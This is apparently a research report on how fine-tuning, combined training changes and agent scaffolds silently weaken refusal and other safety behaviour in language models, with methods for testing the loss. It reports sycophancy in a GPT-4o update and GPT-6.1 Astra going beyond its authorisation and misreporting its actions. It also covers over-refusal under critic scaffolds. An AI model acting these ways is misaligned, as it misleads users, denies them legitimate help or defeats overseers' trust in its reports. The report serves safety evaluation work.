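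They then tested refusal on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, using another language model as the judge. The figures are percentages averaged over five random seeds. The answers' shares of the loss follow from the formula above.

| Weighting | Loss share of final answers | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 95.5 | 19.8 | 75.7 | 58.2 |
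| α = 1 (ordinary) | 5 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| α = 0.5 | 19 | 82.9 | 7.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| α = 0 | 50 | 85.7 | 10.2 | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| α = −0.5 | 81 | 89.2 | 11.3 | 77.9 | 64.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 14.5 points. Equal weighting recovered about a third of that loss and improved refusal in all five seeds, while the one-point difference in mathematics accuracy was not statistically significant. Putting even more weight on the answers preserved more refusals but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

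Ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 12.5 points, almost as much as it reduced refusals of harmful ones. The model mostly became less likely to refuse either kind of prompt. The difference between the two refusal rates, which measures how well the model distinguishes them, fell by only 2 points. Reweighting increased that difference again, but these changes are small and Heimann and Jacob calculated them from averages, so they are weaker evidence than the change in refusals of harmful prompts.

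It is less clear why the weighting mattered. The final answer usually follows from the reasoning before it, so it should be easy to predict. Moving weight onto it may reduce the pressure to imitate the long worked solutions, so the model changes less overall. Heimann and Jacob cite the matched accuracy as evidence that the model did not simply learn less. But accuracy depends only on the final answer, so the model may still have learned less of the solutions' style. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, stopped at the same accuracy, would show whether the weighting does anything beyond making the model change less.

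The content of the task also affected refusal. Llama 3.2 3B still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, but only 49.6% after the same procedure on Alpaca. Alpaca's general instructions train the model to provide what a user asks for, which may counteract refusal more directly than training on worked calculations does. Heimann and Jacob caution that their equal weighting would not suit data like Alpaca, where most of each response is content the developer wants the model to learn.

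### Whether refusal is erased or bypassed

If the decline in refusal is catastrophic forgetting, methods that prevent other kinds of forgetting should also protect refusal. *Unforgotten Safety* reports that distillation, one such method, does protect it, which supports the forgetting explanation. This result shows that the decline is avoidable, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning erases what the model learned about refusing or only stops the model from using it.

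*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues for the second possibility, that the model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. The best evidence is that refusal returns quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on only 10 safety examples reduced attack success to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

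Refusal also partly returned without training. When the researchers made each answer begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry", attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The models could still complete a refusal, but the researchers had started it for them, so the result is little evidence of whether the models still recognised harmful requests. Testing the same opening on harmless requests would help show this, because a model that still recognised the difference should apologise and then answer more often than it does for harmful ones.

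The researchers also looked for the damage inside the model by measuring how sensitive refusals were to changes in one part of its last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, this sensitivity had increased 11.2 times, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. However, they calculated sensitivity from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, and these gradients tend to grow when the model predicts the texts less well. The increase could therefore be a result of losing refusal rather than its cause.

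In another test, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations after the last layer with those of the safe model, at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But those activations almost entirely determine the next token, so replacing them would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Replacing activations in earlier layers restored less of the preference, which is better evidence that later layers matter.

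### What a shortage of capacity could explain

Capacity could explain some of the gradual decline. Attack success rose with more passes through the mathematics and query data, as it might if the model were using more of its parameters for the task. In the LoRA runs on Alpaca, going from 100 to 5,000 examples raised attack success and also lowered MMLU scores by a few points, so the model was losing more than refusal. The contrast between Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B after 100 mathematics problems also fits this explanation, since the smaller model became much more harmful. But the two models come from different families and had different safety training, so size is only one possible reason.

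Capacity does not explain why filtering the updates preserved refusal, because the filtered models had the same number of parameters as the ordinary ones and learned the same task about equally well. It is also hard to explain by capacity why 25 updates were enough to undo refusal, or why 10 examples restored it. The effect of reweighting the mathematics problems is also evidence against the capacity explanation, though the reweighted models may have learned less of the worked solutions.

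These results rule out a shortage of capacity only for the models and tasks tested. Each filtered model learned one narrow task, and a model that learned dozens might run out of parameters that serve both refusal and everything else. Developers could test this by repeating the filtered runs with more and more tasks on several sizes of one model family. If the smaller models lost either refusal or task accuracy while the larger ones kept both, limited capacity would be the likely cause.

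## Changes that pass tests alone and fail together

Developers of commercial models usually make several changes at once, and changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to please users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

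OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed and tested

OpenAI updates models like this one partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour.

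According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the sycophancy worse. Memory had also aggravated it in some cases but not, as far as OpenAI knew, in general. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

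OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results, including the tests of behaviour. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

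The user trial was a poor check on this update because such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well in the trial even if its advice has become less honest.

This was a failure of reward signals, and neither account suggests that GPT-4o lacked the capacity to give honest advice along with everything else it did. It most resembles a rare task getting too little training signal, because the part of the reward that favoured honest answers became a smaller share of the total.

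### How two harmless changes can add up

Suppose a candid answer earns 0.4 more reward than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce this margin by 0.25. With either change alone, the candid answer still earns 0.15 more, so training favours it. With both, the flattering answer earns 0.10 more, so training favours flattery. OpenAI has published no such figures, and the effects of real changes may not simply add up.

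The changes in this example can cause a failure simply by adding up. Each uses up more than half of the same margin, and a test that only counts flattering answers may detect almost no change until the margin is gone. A model can switch from refusing a request to complying with it in the same way.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception block a release even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over such problems. OpenAI had designed the model to carry out complex tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose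 what it had done.

The model had improved in other respects. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

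These results may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily could also be more inclined to look for a way around a restriction. But the news reports include no scores or explanation of which training changes caused the problem, so the case is not evidence that harmless changes combined badly or that the model ran out of capacity. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI measured the behaviours that got worse and acted on the results before release.

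### Other kinds of combination

The GPT-4o update combined training changes, all of which affected the final model's parameters. Combining changes can also cause problems when the parameters stay the same.

A single input can require several capabilities, and the circuits for those capabilities may interfere with each other. For example, a harmful request can come in French inside a programming task. Developers can also combine a model with tools and other software, which changes the text the model receives and what happens to its answers. If the software causes the failure, developers may be able to fix it without retraining the model, whereas OpenAI had to replace the GPT-4o update.

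### The same models inside different scaffolds

A *scaffold* is software that organises how a model works on a task, for instance by giving it tools or calling it several times. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much scaffolds change safety scores. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

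He gave six models the same questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model simply answered. The ReAct scaffold let it reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second instance of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model divided the question into sub-questions, answered each separately, and combined the results.

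The questions came from four test sets. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a third set measures sycophancy. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and scored 60,112. Most of the excluded answers were to the sycophancy questions, for which the service had supplied the wrong version of Gemini.

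In the table, the direct scores are the percentage of safe answers, and the next three columns give the change in percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that resisted sycophancy.

| Model | All tests, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce | Sycophancy test, direct | Sycophancy test, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | 49.0 | 32.2 |
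| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | 11.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – | – |
| *All models* | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | 33.8 | 34.2 |

Overall, ReAct and the critic made little difference, while map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The average score on the sycophancy test barely changed under map-reduce because Opus got worse by 16.8 points and Llama got better by 18.8. A developer who used that average to choose a scaffold for Opus would have missed Opus's decline.

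Map-reduce also moved scores in different directions on different tests. Scores on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and scores on BBQ fell too, while the combined score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points. Despite that rise, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests, with over-refusal falling from 57.1% to 37.1%.

The combined score can easily hide a fall like Llama's, because only 125 of the 500 requests are harmful and the other 375 are harmless. A fall of 11.2 points on the harmful requests lowers the combined score by 2.8 points. A model could offset this by lowering its refusal rate on the harmless requests by 3.7 points.

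These effects were hard to foresee. Gringras made four predictions about particular tests and confirmed only one, that a critic would reduce sycophancy. The critic reduced it by 2.1 points on average.

### Where the answer options went

Much of the damage from map-reduce came from lost information. Three of the four test sets are multiple-choice, but the model usually left out the answer options when it divided a question into sub-questions. Gringras recorded the text sent at each step for 150 questions, 75 of which contained option markers. The markers appeared in none of the first sub-questions, 3 of the second and 5 of the third. The model saw the options again only when it combined its partial answers.

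He then repeated 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA under map-reduce, this time attaching the answer options to every sub-question. Opus gave 186 safe answers, up from 157 without the options and close to the 189 it gave when asked directly. GPT-5.2 rose from 146 to 158, recovering 40% of its loss from the 176 it gave when asked directly. Llama recovered none of its loss. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

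A smaller comparison, which tested DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, fits this explanation. Accuracy fell by 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, but by only 4 with a version built in LangChain, a common agent framework. The LangChain version added the original question to each step.

Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on sycophancy, and missing options do not explain why. One possible reason is that Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or stated opinions twice as often as Llama's. Models resisted sycophancy in 25.4% of cases when the sub-questions repeated such details, compared with 39.7% when the sub-questions left them out. This is only a correlation, and questions that invite sycophancy may also be the ones where such details are hardest to leave out.

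The format of a question can change a score even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3% when Gringras replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions. Another model judged the open-ended answers, so the scoring may explain part of the difference. The estimated gap between formats on BBQ has also changed, from 16.2 points in an earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, to 4.8 in the current paper.

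### A critic that makes models too cautious

The critic's small average effect also hid a larger change. Some BBQ questions cannot be answered from the passage provided, and the unbiased response is to say so. With a critic, accuracy on these questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on questions the passage does answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. This resembles the over-refusal that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found after supervised replay.

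Gringras tested whether the extra calls or the instructions were responsible by running chains of four calls that differed only in wording. Neutral wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. The content of the instructions therefore mattered more than the number of calls, and an instruction that helps one behaviour can harm another.

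The study shows that a model's scores can fall when developers combine it with other software, such as a scaffold. The models' parameters never changed, so forgetting cannot explain the lower scores. The lower scores also do not suggest that the models lacked capacity, because each had done better on the same questions without the scaffold.

The small effect of ReAct is less reassuring than it seems. In the records that show it, models used a tool only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the scaffold called the model just once. None of the tools could reach the internet or change anything outside the test. Gringras also built his testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models he tested, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when he excluded Opus.

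### Why safe behaviour may not carry over to a new task

An agent may be able to do some tasks safely and also do a new task, yet fail to do the new one safely. It fails to combine these capabilities within one input. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures are partly inherent in safety, because the relationship between a task and the right action can be more complicated when the action must also be safe.

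They prove a version of this for a simple problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. The system has a state x, a list of numbers that could represent positions and speeds. At each step the state becomes

Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A task is a matrix Q, which sets the cost of letting each part of the state drift from zero, while a fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. The agent uses a controller K, another matrix, and acts by the rule u = Kx.

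For each task, the ordinary controller minimises average cost under random disturbances. The safe controller minimises cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size, a requirement called H∞-robustness. Learning many tasks means learning a function that maps any Q to the right K.

Slutzky and colleagues measure how steep this function is by its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it. If the constant is 2, two tasks that differ by 0.1 have controllers that differ by at most 0.2. If it is 20, the controllers can differ by as much as 2, so the right controller for one task is a much less reliable guide to the right controller for a similar task.

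Their theorem states that the constant for safe controllers is at least c times the constant for ordinary ones, where

c = α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).

Here ‖A‖ is the most that the state can carry over from one step to the next if nothing acts on it, ‖B‖ is the greatest effect an action can have, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when actions are penalised less. The factor α is at most 1 and measures how closely these extremes coincide in one part of the system. If α is 1, ‖B‖ is 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ is 1, then c is 1/(3‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.01, the function for safe controllers is at least 33 times as steep, and at 0.1, at least 3.3 times.

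The reason is clearest when ‖A‖ is small. Each disturbance then fades quickly by itself, so the ordinary controller has little to correct in any task, and its steepness is at most proportional to ‖A‖. The minimum steepness of a safe controller, however, does not shrink with ‖A‖.

At ‖A‖ = 0.35, c is only 0.95, so the theorem does not guarantee that safety is harder. The theorem also requires the system to be sufficiently stable and its matrices to be symmetric and compatible in a particular sense. In simulations, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently larger for safe controllers, even when these conditions did not hold. But a Lipschitz constant describes the steepest part of a function, which could be in a region that real tasks never reach. Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier research to connect the constant with how well a network generalises.

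### Copying a careful teacher

In each experiment, Slutzky and colleagues measured generalisation directly by training one student to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a teacher that ignored safety, then testing both on new tasks.

The linear experiment used the system from the theorem, with 800 training tasks. In the quadcopter experiment, a small network flew a simulated drone to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to handle the worst gusts with a force of up to 20% of the drone's weight.

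The last experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model, which worked with customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn them before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The student models learned from 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account with a name and phone number, and were tested on six new kinds.

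For the linear system and the quadcopter, the table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the correct action. For customer records, it gives the percentage of actions that differed from the teacher's. The figures for training tasks come from situations the student had not seen.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.34 |
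| Linear system | Safe | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| Quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.006 | 1.4 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with gusts | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Customer records | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In every experiment, the student with the safe teacher did about as well as the ordinary student on training tasks but much worse on new ones. With customer records, moving to new tasks raised its error by 9.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary student. A shortage of capacity for the training tasks does not explain this gap, because it would have made the student worse on those tasks too.

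The customer-record result is the closest to a real product and also the hardest to interpret. An action counts as correct only if it matches the teacher's exactly, so a proper warning in different words counts as an error, and the figure doesn't measure how often the student broke the rules. The student also never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples. Commercial agents usually receive written instructions, which might help them apply the same rule to a new task.

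Slutzky and colleagues conclude that training on more examples of safe behaviour may not be enough, and suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. Still, their linear experiments leave some room for hope that training on more tasks would help. When they trained a network to predict the controllers themselves, using 64,000 tasks instead of 800, the error on new tasks was 12.7% for safe controllers and 0.14% for ordinary ones. Safety was still far harder to generalise, but the error for safe controllers was less than a third of the 40.2% in the smaller experiment. The student networks in the two experiments had different things to learn, so the number of tasks may not account for all of the improvement. If it accounts for much of it, learning more tasks could make an agent's safe behaviour more general, provided that the training demonstrates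 safe behaviour on each task.

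## How to test for silent loss when capabilities are added

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Before training, a developer who wants to avoid a similar gap has to list the behaviours the model must keep. Each entry has to be specific enough that a tester can write prompts for it and decide whether each answer passes, such as "Refuse requests for help with a weapon, in every language the product supports" rather than "Be safe".

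### What to measure

Each safety behaviour needs a second measure for the opposite failure. Refusal tests also need to measure over-refusal, because replay can remove nearly all harmful answers while making a model refuse many harmless requests. Sycophancy tests also need to measure how often the model contradicts users who are right.

Testing a behaviour also requires more than one set of prompts. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both forms of replay on Llama, its attack success rate on HarmBench averaged 1.1% over the six task orders, down from 5.8% for the original model. On the harmful requests in OR-Bench, the rate rose from 4.1% to 4.7%. A developer who used only HarmBench would have concluded that the new model was safer than the original.

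A count of harmful answers doesn't show how harmful they are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on general instructions and tested them on 440 harmful requests. When a model complied with a request for hate speech, they also scored the answer for toxicity. Fine-tuning made Mistral's answers more toxic on average, and its worst answers much more toxic. Llama complied more often as training went on, but the average toxicity of its answers changed less.

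### Seeds and checkpoints

Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data with the same settings, Llama complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Using more test prompts would make the estimate for each model more precise but would not reduce the difference between the models.

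A developer deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint only needs to test that checkpoint thoroughly. To claim that new tasks weaken refusal, the developer has to train models with and without the new tasks, using several seeds for each. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the difference between one model of each kind has a standard error of 3.5 points, however many prompts the developer uses. With five models of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

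Measuring over-refusal may require more random seeds than measuring harmful compliance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. Over 12 passes through the data, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for harmful compliance and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by one answer misclassifies 7.6% of them. Sampling several answers per prompt will reveal the borderline cases, but adding new prompts usually improves an estimate of the overall failure rate more.

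The developer should measure both harmful answers and over-refusal at every saved checkpoint, because the last checkpoint may be neither the best nor the worst. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful answers after each task but over-refusal only after the last, so their results can't show when replay made the models too cautious. In *Safety for Whom?*, further training sometimes reduced over-refusal while harmful compliance rose. A developer who tracked only one of these measures could easily stop training at the wrong point.

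### Per-task loss beside aggregate loss

The next step is to plot the loss on stored examples of each behaviour beside the aggregate loss, using the same examples at every checkpoint. This takes little compute because the model only has to score existing text. The warning sign is a rise in one behaviour's loss while the aggregate loss falls.

For refusal, the opening of the answer deserves its own curve. A useful quantity is the margin

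ln P(refusal opening) − ln P(compliant opening).

In the earlier example, the probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.6 to 0.4, so the margin fell from +0.405 to −0.405. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes only when the margin crosses zero, so a developer who tracks the margin can see it shrinking before the answer changes.

These curves do not replace tests of the model's own answers. The loss on stored refusals can rise because the model now refuses in different words, and it can stay low because the model has memorised the stored examples.

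### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model fails on 2% of harmful requests and the developer wants to detect a rise to 4%. Testers commonly ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the failure rates are p₁ before and p₂ after, each checkpoint needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

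prompts. The factor 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 7% | 270 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested refusal with 240 harmful requests and over-refusal with sets of 500 and 250 harmless ones. With 240 requests, a developer would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. The rate would have to reach about 7.4% for the chance of detection to be 80%. This sample was big enough to detect the large declines they found, but a product team usually wants to catch a problem before it grows that large.

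The formula assumes that each checkpoint gets its own random sample of prompts. A developer who gives both checkpoints the same prompts and compares their answers to each one can use far fewer prompts. If the later checkpoint still fails on every prompt that the earlier one failed on, about 400 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If failures at the two checkpoints are unrelated, the developer still needs about 1,140.

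Errors by an automated judge further increase the number of prompts needed. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful, a true rise from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from about 4% to 6%, which takes about 1,900 prompts to detect.

The table also shows why a developer should compare each new version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. Suppose ten successive updates each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 2% to 7%. Detecting the first rise would take 13,800 prompts, so every update could pass a comparison with the one before it. Detecting the full rise by comparing the last version with the original would take only 270 prompts.

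A perfect score still leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that passes all 300 could therefore still fail about 1% of the time, giving 10,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the model would have to pass about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

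Testing many behaviours also produces false alarms. If 50 behaviours have not changed and the developer tests each at the 5% level, an average of 2.5 will appear to have changed. Repeating the tests at ten checkpoints raises the average to 25. Testing each behaviour at the 0.1% level would lower the average for 50 tests to 0.05, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would then take about 2,480 prompts.

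Retesting only the behaviours that raised an alarm, using new prompts, often takes less work. On average, about one false alarm would recur in the retest for every eight rounds of 50 tests. But if each stage has 80% power, both would detect a real rise only 64% of the time, so the retest should be larger than the original test.

### Why combinations need their own tests

Small failure rates matter more when a model has to complete many steps. If an agent performs 20 independent steps and gets each right 99% of the time, it gets all of them right in 82% of sessions (0.99²⁰). At 97% per step, that falls to 54%.

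By the formula above, a developer who tested single steps would need about 765 at each checkpoint to detect the drop from 99% to 97%. Testing complete sessions would require about 42 sessions, or 840 steps. That is a similar number of steps, but complete sessions can also reveal failures that occur only when one step follows another. Real steps are not independent, so more than 82% of sessions will succeed if the failures cluster in a few difficult ones, and fewer than 82% will succeed if a long session makes each step harder than it was in isolation.

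Capabilities that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that when a forbidden goal requires several capabilities at once, two agents can reach it together even if neither can alone. Testing each agent separately therefore cannot guarantee that the combined system is safe.

Testing every combination of capabilities separately soon becomes impractical. Thirty capabilities form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. At 1,140 prompts per combination, the pairs would take about 496,000 prompts per checkpoint and the triples about 4.6 million.

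### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many options, and often solve it with a *covering array*. This is a list of configurations in which every pair of on/off options appears in all four combinations: both on, both off, and each on without the other. One configuration tests many pairs at once, so the list can be short.

NIST, the US standards agency, gives an array for four options that uses only five of the 16 possible configurations. Here it is with four example capabilities.

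| Configuration | French | Code | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

To use the array, a developer would send the model the same kinds of harmful request in each configuration. In configuration 4, for example, the requests would be in French and involve code, with memory enabled and web search disabled.

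Eight configurations are enough to test every pair of 30 capabilities in all four on/off combinations. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* describes a simple construction. One configuration has every capability off, and each capability is on in a different set of four of the other seven. Any two of these sets share a configuration, because two sets with none in common would need eight, so both capabilities are on together at least once. The sets are different but equal in size, so each includes a configuration that the other lacks, where only one of the two capabilities is on. The configuration with everything off covers the remaining combination.

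There are 35 ways to choose four configurations from seven, which leaves five to spare. The general rule, which Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, attribute to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer, is that k on/off options need the smallest number of configurations N for which

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven configurations cover up to 15 capabilities and eight cover up to 35, so 30 capabilities need eight. At 1,140 prompts per configuration, the test would take 9,120 prompts instead of 496,000.

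In this construction, each configuration turns on about 17 of the 30 capabilities, except the one with everything off. No realistic prompt requires 17 skills at once, so the method works better for features that a product can enable together, such as tools and memory, than for skills that a single request draws on. It could also work for training changes like those OpenAI combined in the GPT-4o update. With four such changes, five training runs would cover every pair.

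When a configuration fails, the developer still has to find the cause among about 136 pairs of capabilities that were on together. One capability can also hide the effect of another. For example, a strict content filter could block the harmful answers that a different pair would have produced.

Testing every pair of capabilities together does not guarantee that every triple is tested. Suppose capability A is on in configurations 2 to 5, B in 2, 3, 6 and 7, and C in 4 to 7. Each pair is on together in two configurations, but all three are never on at once. A general bound in Sarkar and Colbourn's paper shows that about 78 configurations are enough to cover all triples of 30 on/off capabilities, and careful constructions usually need fewer.

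### Do failures in learned models involve few factors?

Covering arrays work well for software because most faults depend on few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and reviewed earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Sarkar and Colbourn summarise such research as showing that testing all pairs finds about 70% of faults and testing all triples finds about 90%.

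The share varies between kinds of software. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of a spacecraft planning program, in which testing all pairs found over 80% of some types of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. They warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and that it assumes each variable has few distinct values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that tests of combinations are not guaranteed to find every defect.

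Language models fit these conditions poorly. A conversation is a sequence of events, and there are countless ways to write a request in French. A software fault usually recurs under the same conditions, but a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Errors can also accumulate. In the estimates for circuits that share neurons, noise grows with the number of active circuits, so a model might fail with ten capabilities in use even though every pair and triple works. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures come from interactions between only a few factors, and that researchers have applied it to deep learning mainly to generate varied tests.

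A direct test of covering arrays on learned models gave mixed results. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about images. They distorted the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each distortion had four strengths, which gave 40 tests with a single distortion and 400 tests pairing an image distortion with a question distortion for every question.

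Two Qwen models answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly both without distortion and in all 40 single tests. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed overall, but 28.7% and 25.8% of these questions, respectively, failed at least one, so the average failure rate did not show how many questions were affected. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while less than 1% of similar tests that had passed failed when repeated, so random variation explains little of the result.

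They then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43 | 44 |
| Covering array for pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest distortions first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

The covering arrays used the type and strength of each distortion as four separate factors and included every pair of values. They did better than random choice but missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions, because failures often depended on a particular combination of all four factors. A developer with records of how earlier models failed would do better to start with the combinations that made them fail.

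These tests covered blurred images and typing errors rather than new capabilities, and none measured safety. Still, the results support using a covering array as a first check and adding tests of combinations that users are likely to need or that have failed before.

### An experiment to separate the causes

These tests can show that a behaviour has weakened, but not whether the number of tasks, the amount of practice or the size of the model is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to train several models, varying only one of these factors at a time.

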